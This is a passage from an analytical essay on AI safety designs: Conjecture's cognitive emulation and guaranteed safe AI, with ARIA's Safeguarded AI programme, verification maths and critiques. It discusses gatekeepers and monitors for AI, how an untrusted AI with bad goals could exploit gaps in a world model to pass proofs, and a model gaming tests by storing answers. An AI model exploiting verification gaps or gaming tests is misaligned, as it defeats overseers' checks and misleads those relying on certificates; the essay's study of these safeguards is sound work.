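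Harder tasks would require changes to the model itself, and at this point the roadmap ran into a problem that affected all its earlier steps. A general model used in a narrow role keeps its other abilities, which also weakens Drexler's services. Conjecture acknowledged that nobody can list what such a model already contains and that working it out afterwards seemed hopeless. In the insurance example, the model that sorts letters may also be able to write convincing fraudulent ones, and only the surrounding software prevents this.

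The fourth phase was supposed to remove this problem. Conjecture imagined an "empty language model", which would learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had concluded from each, and undo any addition that had unwanted effects. It is an open question whether reasoning can be separated from facts in this way, since a model can hardly learn what "because" means without reading about some causes and effects. Conjecture said it couldn't afford to train such a model, and worked instead on predicting what existing models would learn from fine-tuning.

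The case for calling the systems bounded is weakest for their neural parts. In its 2023 proposal, Conjecture promised to understand a system well enough to keep it in the human range. Nearly two years later, its method for doing this with the neural parts was still speculative, although Conjecture reported significant progress and thought it knew how to proceed.

### What readers doubted

Many early readers of the 2023 proposal complained that it contained too little to judge. One thought it read more like a wish than a research plan. Conjecture had explained that it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. It already had a policy on information that might be dangerous to publish, and had encouraged other organisations to adopt similar ones. But another reader asked why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI from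 the people building it.

The secrecy makes sense if the method also makes AI more capable, and Conjecture later argued that the same engineering would make AI both safer and more useful. If so, a competitor could take the reliable parts and ignore the limits. But the secrecy prevented outsiders from finding mistakes or contributing. One reader remarked that Conjecture's earlier work on understanding neural networks had been useful to other researchers whatever happened to the company, whereas cognitive emulation would achieve almost nothing unless Conjecture succeeded on an extraordinary scale. Another thought this was a reason to try it, since so few people attempt such projects.

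Readers also doubted that the work could be finished in time. One, who had studied both neuroscience and machine learning, guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years, and expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. He thought that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and hundreds or thousands of people. He was unsure of these figures, which assumed a system modelled more closely on the brain than Conjecture had proposed. Others recalled that researchers had spent decades trying to assemble intelligence from understandable parts before neural networks overtook that approach.

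A chess player objected to the chess example. He said he looks only a few moves ahead, and that most of his skill is an intuition about which moves look promising, which he acquired by playing a lot and can't explain or pass on. If other human skills are like this, breaking them into readable steps may leave out the intuition they depend on. Conjecture accepted that much human intuition is Magic too. Its approach therefore suits the insurer's letters better than it suits diagnosing a strange illness or having a new idea in mathematics. Alignment research, which CoEms were supposed to speed up, looks more like the mathematics.

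Human-like reasoning also doesn't guarantee human limits. A single system that thinks like a person, at a person's speed, is roughly equivalent to a new employee, but a thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do a million days' work in one day. No one has had to regulate or manage a workforce like that. Conjecture would have had to limit speed and copying as well as reasoning, and paying customers would most want the limits on speed and copying removed.

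One reader asked how the approach would be adopted if it couldn't compete, and whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban everything else. In February 2024, Leahy said that businesses wanted exactly this approach. But by the end of the year, in replies to readers of the roadmap, he was describing cognitive emulation as a way to stay below superhuman AI and calling the choice of more capable but opaque systems a political matter. The roadmap assumed that humanity would decide not to go straight to superintelligence.

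A critic thought it unwise to depend on governments here, because the line between readable and unreadable systems is blurred and the rewards for crossing it are huge. Another reader doubted that anyone could enforce a pause internationally, and Leahy replied that no technical work could help if nothing stopped reckless developers. That is fair, but it applies to any safe design, so it gives no particular reason to choose his. It also made cognitive emulation a proposal that depends on the world having already agreed to slow down.

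### The company, from 2022 to 2026

Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded Conjecture in early 2022. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built some of the first openly available large language models, so they had direct experience with the mainstream approach. When Conjecture launched publicly that April, its investors included Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. By 2023 the company had reportedly raised about $10 million in venture capital, far less than a frontier developer's budget.

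Before cognitive emulation (CoEm), Leahy recalled, Conjecture spent many months on dead ends, trying to interpret the insides of neural networks and exploring several other approaches. The first ideas for CoEm came in late summer 2022, and the company needed about another year from the start of 2023 to be sure of its direction. By February 2024 it had grown from seven people to 20 and had committed entirely to CoEm. Those 20 people had to do the research, build a product and find customers for it. The programming language and the hosting platform added to the work, and either could have occupied a company of that size.

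In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. That November he took part in the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. He also worked closely with ControlAI, a nonprofit that seeks laws to prevent the development of superintelligence. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

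## Guaranteed safe AI: the design and the dispute over it

Conjecture wanted people to be able to follow an AI's reasoning. Under guaranteed safe AI, an AI could reason in ways nobody can follow, provided that somebody can prove, before it acts, that its action is very unlikely to cause a specified harm. Engineers already do something like this for aircraft controllers, and the dispute is about how much further the method can be extended.

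### From open agency to a position paper

Computer scientists had published plans of this kind by 2020. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published another in December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating jobs that mainstream training tends to mix together: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning, and acting. AI services would draft a scientific model of the world, and people would review each change, much as programmers review one another's code. Other services would help people write down what they wanted. A planner would then look for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in any situation) that did well under the model. A simulator would search for ways the policy could fail, and representatives of the people affected would decide whether to use it.

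Even the sympathetic explainers who wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* granted that this might seem extremely ambitious. It depended on four guesses:

- People can understand a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose.
- Some set of conditions, which people can also understand, makes a human catastrophe unlikely as long as the AI keeps to them.
- A checker can confirm that a trained policy meets those conditions, and can do so soon enough for developers to switch to the method.
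- The AI's task can have a time limit, so that the AI doesn't fix the future permanently.

If any guess was wrong, davidad expected people to find out before deployment, so the plan would fail harmlessly. That is right if nobody can find a proof, but less clear if the world model has a gap, because a bad policy can pass every check against such a model.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet certain rules. Computer scientists call such programs proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Under this plan, if a terrorist group asked an AI to design a virus, the design software wouldn't produce it, the DNA synthesiser wouldn't make it and the drones wouldn't spread it, because each would require a proof of safety first.

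The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one may take a very capable AI, but a program of about 300 lines can check it. Even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false, so people could accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a clever enough attacker may find it. This holds for proofs that exist in principle, but the shortest proof that a large program is safe may be too long for anyone to write down. A program could therefore be safe without anyone being able to prove it. The argument also covers only the computer, while most of the harms they worry about happen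 outside it.

In May 2024 davidad, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published the position paper that named this family of plans guaranteed safe AI. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the previous November, several of them had realised how similar their plans were. The group made a more moderate claim than Tegmark and Omohundro had earlier. They accept a limit on the probability of harm where absolute proof is out of reach, and they want testing to continue. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

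### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes how the relevant part of the world responds to actions. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

In symbols, let π be the AI's policy and m the world model. The specification assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier V calculates a range that must contain this number. The system qualifies if

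V(π, m) ⊆ A,

where A is the range that people have agreed to accept, for example everything from zero to one in a million.

The world model can leave some probabilities open. For example, records may show that storms bring down a certain power line once in 50 years, but there are no such records for a new kind of car charger, so the model can allow for anywhere from none to all of the chargers being in use at six in the evening. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possibility in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since they doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

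They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or an opaque trained simulator (0–1) | Models of cause and effect that AI helps to write and people test or audit (2–3) | A model with a proof that it follows from physics (4); a specification that holds in every possible world, with no model needed (5) |
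| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' impressions, or a rule in plain language that an opaque AI interprets (0–2) | Formal rules for limited properties, rules that use learned concepts, or AI-written rules that people audit (3–5) | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general (6); everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or tests of increasing thoroughness (0–5) | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what a finite search has missed (8); a sound limit on the probability of failure (9); the same with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

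In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The highest grade for a world model suits only some claims. A programmer can prove that a program always sorts a list alphabetically, whatever happens outside the computer, but can't prove in the same way that a grid will keep running. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. But a high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade elsewhere, since even a flawless proof based on an opaque simulator shows only how the AI would behave in the simulator.

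### A gatekeeper for a power grid

In this design, the AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them. ARIA, the British research agency that built a programme on davidad's plan, calls the component that does this a gatekeeper. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) mentions balancing electricity grids as one use.

Suppose the operator of a regional grid wants an AI to design a controller for its batteries and gas plants. The specification allows the controller at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an outage in more than 10,000 homes. The world model contains the equations for how electricity flows, failure rates for each line and power station, and a range of possible demand for every hour.

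The AI proposes a controller, and the verifier rejects it because, on a windless January evening with one power line already down, it would empty the batteries by 6 p.m. and have nothing left if a gas plant failed. The AI's next controller always keeps some charge in reserve. The verifier proves that it meets the specification for every level of demand in the range, and the gatekeeper lets the operator connect it.

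From then on, a monitor compares the real grid with the model. If demand goes outside the model's range, a simpler backup controller takes over, because leaving a live grid uncontrolled would be as dangerous as leaving a moving car uncontrolled. The operator can also certify the controller for a short period at a time, so the verifier doesn't have to cover as much of the future.

But the model may leave something out. Perhaps thousands of homes have batteries from the same manufacturer, and a faulty software update switches them all off at once. Let ε be the certified probability of an outage and q the probability that the model omits a relevant hazard. If an omitted hazard always causes an outage, which is the worst case, then

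P(outage) ≤ (1 − q)ε + q.

With ε at one in a million and q at 1 per cent, the limit is 0.01000099, or about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the figure on the certificate. A stronger proof that lowered ε to one in a billion would still leave the limit at about 1 per cent. With ε at one in a million, a limit of two in a million would require the operator to be sure enough of the model to put q at one in a million too.

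The true risk may be lower than this limit. If the monitor and the backup controller prevent nine in ten of the outages that omitted hazards would cause, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, still a thousand times the certified figure. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar allowance for a model that might go wrong at any step. The risk of error builds up over time, as it does over the steps of Conjecture's jobs. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong each day, the chance of meeting the specification over a year is about 96 per cent. No proof supplies this error rate or q, so people who know grids have to estimate both, partly from how often earlier models missed something.

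An AI that searches hard for a controller can make the problem worse. Some controllers will pass only because the model has a gap, and an AI with bad goals would look for those. A reader of davidad's post remarked that anything capable of finding the plan also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. It therefore makes sense to assume the worst case in the formula when the AI is untrusted.

To deal with this, davidad wanted pessimistic models, with ranges wide enough to include at least one possibility that would expose any given trick. If the ranges are too wide, though, no controller will pass. For example, a model in which every home battery may switch off at any moment might rule out every controller. The same reader thought that most of the difficulty in davidad's plan lay in finding ranges that stop bad plans but let some useful ones through, and that if this is possible, a small example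 should be able to show it. By the reader's account, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

### How much of the world can anyone model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the gaps will be enormous for the threats people worry about most. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars also use verified components, but no manufacturer offers a proof that its cars won't crash.

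Biology looks far harder. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took several years and filled 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says proofs of DNA safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

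One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a proposal nobody had made. The commenter is right about one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because the machine could simply check each order against a list. But the position paper also describes a "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Unlike the synthesiser, this agent would need a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson's criticism applies to it in full.

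Some of the argument concerns physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro, in a comment on Dickson's post, answered that the known laws already cover everything in ordinary human experience. He may well be right, but this doesn't help much, because even perfect physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has worked out how water freezes from quantum theory without repeatedly looking at experiments.

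Omohundro's better answer was that engineers can design things so that proofs about them are possible, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary program or grid. This works well for protecting a system that its owners designed, but much less well for showing that the system won't harm anything else. A commenter who favours proof-carrying code gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knew about. To rule this out, the proof would need to account for the bug.

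Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. I find no good answer to this in Dickson's post. Being able to challenge the assumptions is a reason to want the grid operator's model even if it has a 1 per cent chance of missing something.

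They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The dangerous AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

### Writing down what counts as harm

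Engineers can count outages, so the grid's specification is fairly easy to write. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead use a simpler measure, such as a list of forbidden topics, but it may match people's judgement in ordinary use and then fail when a capable AI searches for answers that satisfy it.

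As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the grid controller cuts off one town to prevent a regional blackout. If the town would have lost power anyway, the controller did it no harm. If the controller could have cut off the neighbouring town instead, it did harm the first town, though the other choice would have harmed the neighbours. Whether this violates the specification depends on whose welfare the specification measures and what level of supply it treats as normal, and people have to decide both before anyone can prove that the controller meets it.

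The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to cover everything people value. In his 2022 plan, davidad wanted a condition that fell well short of that but still ruled out human extinction. He compared it to law, which has reduced bad behaviour by setting fairly clear limits. It can also help to specify the behaviour of a whole system. For example, nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but a specification can require that a self-driving car doesn't hit one.

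Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing after that. An AI can fully satisfy a limit of one outage in a million, but not a demand for "as much cheap electricity as possible". They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what people want, and a reward in reinforcement learning can indeed be wrong in the same ways. But developers rarely present a reward as a guarantee, and a certificate for the wrong specification could make people more confident than they should be.

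### Proofs about networks and proofs about their output

Tegmark and Omohundro agree with their critics that the inside of a language model is far too messy to verify easily. Even ordinary software is hard to verify. Programmers have produced a complete proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but it took a huge amount of work.

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't generally require a proof about the network. If a language model writes the grid controller as 2,000 lines of ordinary code, the proof only has to show that those lines meet the specification. It doesn't have to show that the model would never write a bad controller, whatever anyone asked for. The proof holds even if the model is opaque and has a bad goal. Dalrymple and colleagues require a proof only about what the AI produces and leave open how developers build the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write both the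 code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

This answer works well when the output is a program or plan that people can check before using it, but less well when the network itself has to act. If a neural network runs the grid from second to second, there may be no time to prove each command safe, so somebody has to verify the network in advance, together with its monitor and backup. The 2022 plan, which involved checking trained policies, could run into the same difficulty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann accepts that a direct proof for such a network may be intractable and proposes a kind of certificate that is easier to produce.

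Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to keep neural networks out of deployed systems entirely by using AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. They argued that networks are better at learning than other software but have no special advantage once training is over, so the code needn't perform any worse. This is a large assumption for translation and conversation, where they acknowledged that trained networks outperform anything people know how to program.

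A chatbot's developer could verify each answer instead of the network, but would still need a model of what readers might do with the answer and a definition of harm. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but he doesn't think they can substitute for work on the safety of general AI, and he expects them to be uncompetitive if developers offer them as a replacement for it.

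Verification also faces theoretical objections. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work showing that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. Problems in this class have no known method that is fast in every case, but many are manageable in practice. Chip designers, for example, routinely check their circuits with programs that solve an NP-complete problem in logic. The result is a stronger argument against trying to verify whatever an AI produces than against asking it for something easy to verify.

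Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with finding proofs, and models that prove theorems have since become much stronger. He expects far less help with building world models and gathering data for them, at least until AI is so capable that the help comes too late. He also doubts that outsiders could use the proofs. Someone with a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring, and a chatbot's customers cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would make later changes harder to hide, but buyers would still have to trust the factory or inspect the hardware.

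Dalrymple and colleagues expect the work required to fall with use, because developers can apply the same specifications and verification tools to one AI system after another. That seems plausible for successive controllers on the same grid. A hospital could reuse the verifier, but somebody would have to write and audit a new world model.

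## What became of guaranteed safe AI after 2024

The British government funded attempts to model the world well enough for guaranteed safe AI while researchers were still arguing about whether anyone could. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made davidad a programme director and published his plan for a programme called Safeguarded AI in February 2024. By that May, ARIA was advertising a budget of £59 million for the programme, which runs until the end of 2027 and is the largest known attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part meant to turn frontier models into guaranteed systems.

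### What ARIA set out to prove

Davidad envisioned keeping the most capable AI inside a secure facility and releasing only narrower systems, each with a proof of safety for one particular use. Suppose a group of hospitals wanted to order drugs more efficiently. Inside the facility, the AI would help experts describe the supply chain, train an ordering system, and search for a proof that the system would almost never let a ward run out of insulin. The hospitals would receive only the ordering system and its proof.

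Davidad's original thesis divided the work into three technical areas and paired each with an objection that it had to overcome.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, with a language and a checker for proofs |
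| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification would cost too much to be competitive | A controller for a complex system that has a proven limit on risk and, in simulation, outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system while mainstream AI was available | An organisation that keeps one running in its everyday operations |

He thought success in any one area would be valuable, and success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI. The third demonstration was an unusually demanding test for a safety proposal because it required a willing customer as well as a working system.

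A better way to order drugs would not make the world safe, and davidad didn't claim that it would. He hoped that a convincing demonstration would change what governments and companies believed was possible, so that they could agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the danger had passed. He described their choice with a simple game. Two powers each decide whether to wait in this way or to race. Let R be what each gets if both wait, P what each gets if both race, and T what one gets by racing while the other waits. The usual definitions are:

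- If P > R, neither power wants an agreement. This is a deadlock.
- If T > R > P, both would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If R is greater than both T and P, each does best by waiting as long as it expects the other to wait. This is a stag hunt.

In davidad's model, the game depends on how long the powers have to wait and how much money guaranteed systems earn in the meantime. He estimated that people expected the safe path to take 30 years of research and earn 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI, which produces a deadlock. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would be enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. He thought the actual figures would be better still, at 10 years and 20 per cent.

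In a stag hunt, both powers do best if neither races, but a power that expects the other to race does best by racing too. The programme could therefore have met all its technical goals without producing an agreement.

### An £18 million award that nobody won

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, for one organisation to do the machine learning. It would fine-tune frontier models to turn experts' descriptions, spreadsheets and scientific papers into formal models, reason consistently about them, and prove limits on risk. It would also train controllers that perform well and hand over to a safer backup when a proof fails. ARIA named Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, as the programme's scientific director.

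ARIA (2025) opened the competition that spring. It offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and in June it invited anyone to apply for the main award. ARIA required a British non-profit with world-class computer security and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, though a leading AI company could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had up to 40 pages to describe the organisation and up to 10 for the research.

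Davidad cared so much about governance because a method for building AI that provably meets any specification would also work for a specification that ignored the people it affected. But the grant's conditions required a machine learning team to design a secure institute, find outside money and plan the institute's long-term finances, all for a two-year grant.

The call also asked applicants to predict how much their own work would improve their results by the end of 2027, and how much general progress in AI would improve them anyway. By the autumn, davidad had become pessimistic about the value a dedicated team could add. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, he said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably "come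 online soon by default".

He now thought ARIA would probably choose no winner. Proposals were due on 1 October, and he recalled not having considered that ARIA could pull out so close to the deadline. When he described the problem to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping, and its chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million into the first technical area, to build better tools.

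### Three reasons to change course

General models threatened to overtake the non-profit's specialised models, as they had threatened Conjecture's products. Unlike Conjecture, ARIA could change its plans without losing customers.

There is some evidence that models were gaining these abilities. In the programme's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann cites a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and get a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically, Verus is a verifier for Rust programs, and Lean usually leaves more of the proof to the model.

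This supports davidad's view of proofs better than his view of the whole job. Every task came with its specification already written, and none required a model to work out how a drug supply chain behaves or what might interrupt it. Dickson had expected AI to help least with that kind of work.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives the same reason for moving the money and adds another, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann doesn't explain how ARIA reached this conclusion. Davidad's game suggests one way the two reasons are connected. If mainstream AI becomes more valuable sooner, a country gives up more by waiting, so the progress that makes proofs easier to produce also makes an agreement harder to reach.

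ARIA gave a further reason when it dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, which would have funded uses such as energy networks and supply chains. The programme had been designed around the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considered false.

Of the three reasons, this one undermines the original architecture the most. A secure facility reduces the danger from a model only if people outside can't get an equally dangerous one. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, the hospitals' certified ordering system may still be useful, but it doesn't restrain the people who download that model.

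### Protecting the target

The new plan puts more effort into making society harder to attack, which Ammann calls societal resilience. ARIA (2026) announced in April that davidad had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years. She had helped run it since before it began, and he stayed on as technical adviser.

Ammann illustrates the need for better tools with a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biological research by itself. The test's designers estimated that this would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. Someone would still have to check whether the model's code was correct, and reading it all might take longer than the model took to write it.

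The toolkit is supposed to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, while people check the assumptions. One component resembles a database that accepts a new theorem only with a proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, so hundreds could try different proofs without waiting for one another. The system would keep failed attempts as well as successful ones. Other tools would help people notice missing assumptions by showing them unusual cases and counterexamples. ARIA plans to make the toolkit open source.

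Before the change of course, ARIA had offered £14.2 million for the software and its interface. It had also offered social scientists £3.4 million for work on questions such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable (ARIA, 2024).

The mathematical groundwork is further along. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, of which it marked 15 as active and seven as closed. One active project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates. These give every state of a system a danger score V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. It follows that

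P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ V(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state. Suppose an AI finds such a score for the ordering system, and the score today is 0.001. If the model of the supply chain is right, the chance that the ward ever runs out of insulin is at most one in a thousand. A checker has to confirm only the three conditions on V, so it doesn't need to simulate years of orders.

Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build important software and prove it secure. Davidad's leading idea had been a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate through dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

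The choice suits formal verification because an attack through a network has to send data to a program, and it is much easier to describe completely how a program responds to data than how a virus affects a body. There was also a precedent in HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA. About a decade earlier, it had put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

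Such software has remained rare because verifying it takes so much work. The proof of seL4, the operating system core that HACMS used, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. The work is urgent because attackers have the same AI. According to Ammann's call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe.

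Even complete success would not prevent most of the cost of cyberattacks. According to the estimate in the call, attacks that work purely by sending data to a program account for 30 to 40 per cent of that cost. The rest comes from attacks that use methods such as tricking employees or tampering with a supplier, which a proof about a firewall cannot prevent.

### What the attacks could measure

ARIA wants three to six teams, each with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million in funding, and a separate group to attack their work. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and the attackers then spend a week trying to break it. The attackers can watch the whole process. In the last week, the team studies the attackers' report and chooses a harder target.

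These attacks could show how often a system with a valid proof has a dangerous gap in its model or specification, a figure that the dispute over guaranteed safe AI has lacked. In a project of 10 to 15 months, three to six teams could each complete five to eight cycles, producing between 15 and 48 verified systems for the attackers to try. If the attackers broke three systems out of 30, a certified risk of one in a million would look far too optimistic. If they broke none, 30 trials would still be too few to rule out a true rate of about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

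Either result would apply mainly to software. A week of attacks on a firewall provides little evidence about how often a model of a hospital or a power grid omits something, and those models will probably have more gaps.

Under Ammann's original timetable, the first teams were to start on 1 September 2026. On 4 September, ARIA opened a rolling round of applications, with the first decisions due at the end of November. It said it would announce the successful teams from the earlier round in the coming months. The projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts late will complete fewer cycles.

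### Uptake beyond the original group

Full adoption of guaranteed safe AI would need a world model, a specification and a verifier working together on a real task, preferably in a project run by people who didn't write the position paper.

ARIA funds a project called SAILS, which has made some progress towards using guaranteed safe AI to make the supply of medicines more reliable. Its leaders, who run the software start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and identified where a guaranteed system would be most useful. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test one. ARIA describes no certified system in operation and gives no figure for improved safety, so SAILS has mainly shown that a company will do the modelling when a public agency pays for it.

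SAILS began in the first phase of the applications area. ARIA has allowed all the projects from that phase to finish and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. Under the old timetable, ARIA would have chosen two to four application areas for a second phase in July 2026 and expected products or real trials by the end of 2027. Without that phase, SAILS and the other projects have a much less certain route from a model to a working product.

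Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two ARIA-funded researchers, published a theoretical paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs for a system's parts into a proof for the whole. If the method works at scale, an operator could replace one battery controller without redoing the proof for the entire grid. It adds to the framework's tools but is not itself a safe AI that anyone could deploy.

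Outside the agency, a small community formed around the idea. A Google Groups mailing list, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, carried a newsletter about progress in the field and a discussion of SafePlanBench, a benchmark still unfinished in January 2025. One member wrote that month that he had just given the first $500 towards it. People evidently cared about the work, but $500 is very little money to start a benchmark.

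The cancelled award required the winner to bring £3.6 million from other funders, so it would have tested whether they wanted to support guaranteed safe AI. ARIA continues to pay for related work. ARIA's *Funding* lists Scaling Trust, a separate £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Part of that money is for research into provable guarantees that would replace security based on testing. Scaling Trust shows that ARIA's interest extends beyond one programme, but it is not support from an independent funder.

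Davidad hoped that frontier developers would use the toolkit to train their models. A model rewarded for passing tests might write a sorting program that only stores the right answers for the ten test lists. A proof checker would reject this program, because the proof has to cover every possible list. Training with the toolkit would give developers harder tasks with more trustworthy rewards, and would give ARIA models that were better at using its tools.

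That is a plausible commercial reason to adopt part of the work, but davidad named no company that had agreed to do so. Such training would also make general models more capable, so a developer could use the proof checker to improve its next coding agent and release the agent without a gatekeeper.

### A retreat from the architecture

ARIA says that it believes in the programme's vision as strongly as before and that faster progress in AI has changed only the path. The 2026 thesis keeps formal models, specifications and proofs, and it still mentions power grids, medical devices and supply chains as later applications. Resilience was already an aim of Davidad's 2024 plan, which counted on guaranteed systems to help defend humanity against rogue AI.

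The new plan is also a better way to produce useful verified systems by the end of 2027. It no longer depends on a new institute keeping up with the general models, and it starts with software, where people have already shown that formally verified systems can withstand serious attacks.

As an alternative architecture, however, guaranteed safe AI lost its most important feature. Under the 2024 plan, frontier AI would have affected the world only through systems that had passed the gatekeeper, whereas the 2026 plan lets developers release frontier models in the ordinary way and uses proofs to protect some of the things those models might be used to attack. A verified firewall is a safety technique rather than an architecture, because removing it would leave an ordinary frontier model. ARIA had good reasons for this retreat, and a research agency could hardly have made the rest of the world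 wait.

The new plan also relies more on the safety methods that davidad had wanted to improve on. In his original thesis, he argued that testing and similar techniques could not reliably make frontier models safe, even in combination. Each proof in the new toolkit still holds regardless of the goals of the AI that found it. But Ammann acknowledges that how much useful work people can get from these agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

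She has also left open whether to invite another round of applications in 2027, possibly in fields beyond cybersecurity. If a hospital or grid operator came to rely on a certified controller, that would answer davidad's third objection, that nobody would really use one. The programme is due to end in December 2027, so a team funded in that round would have less than a year to find such a customer.

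## Scientist AI and LawZero

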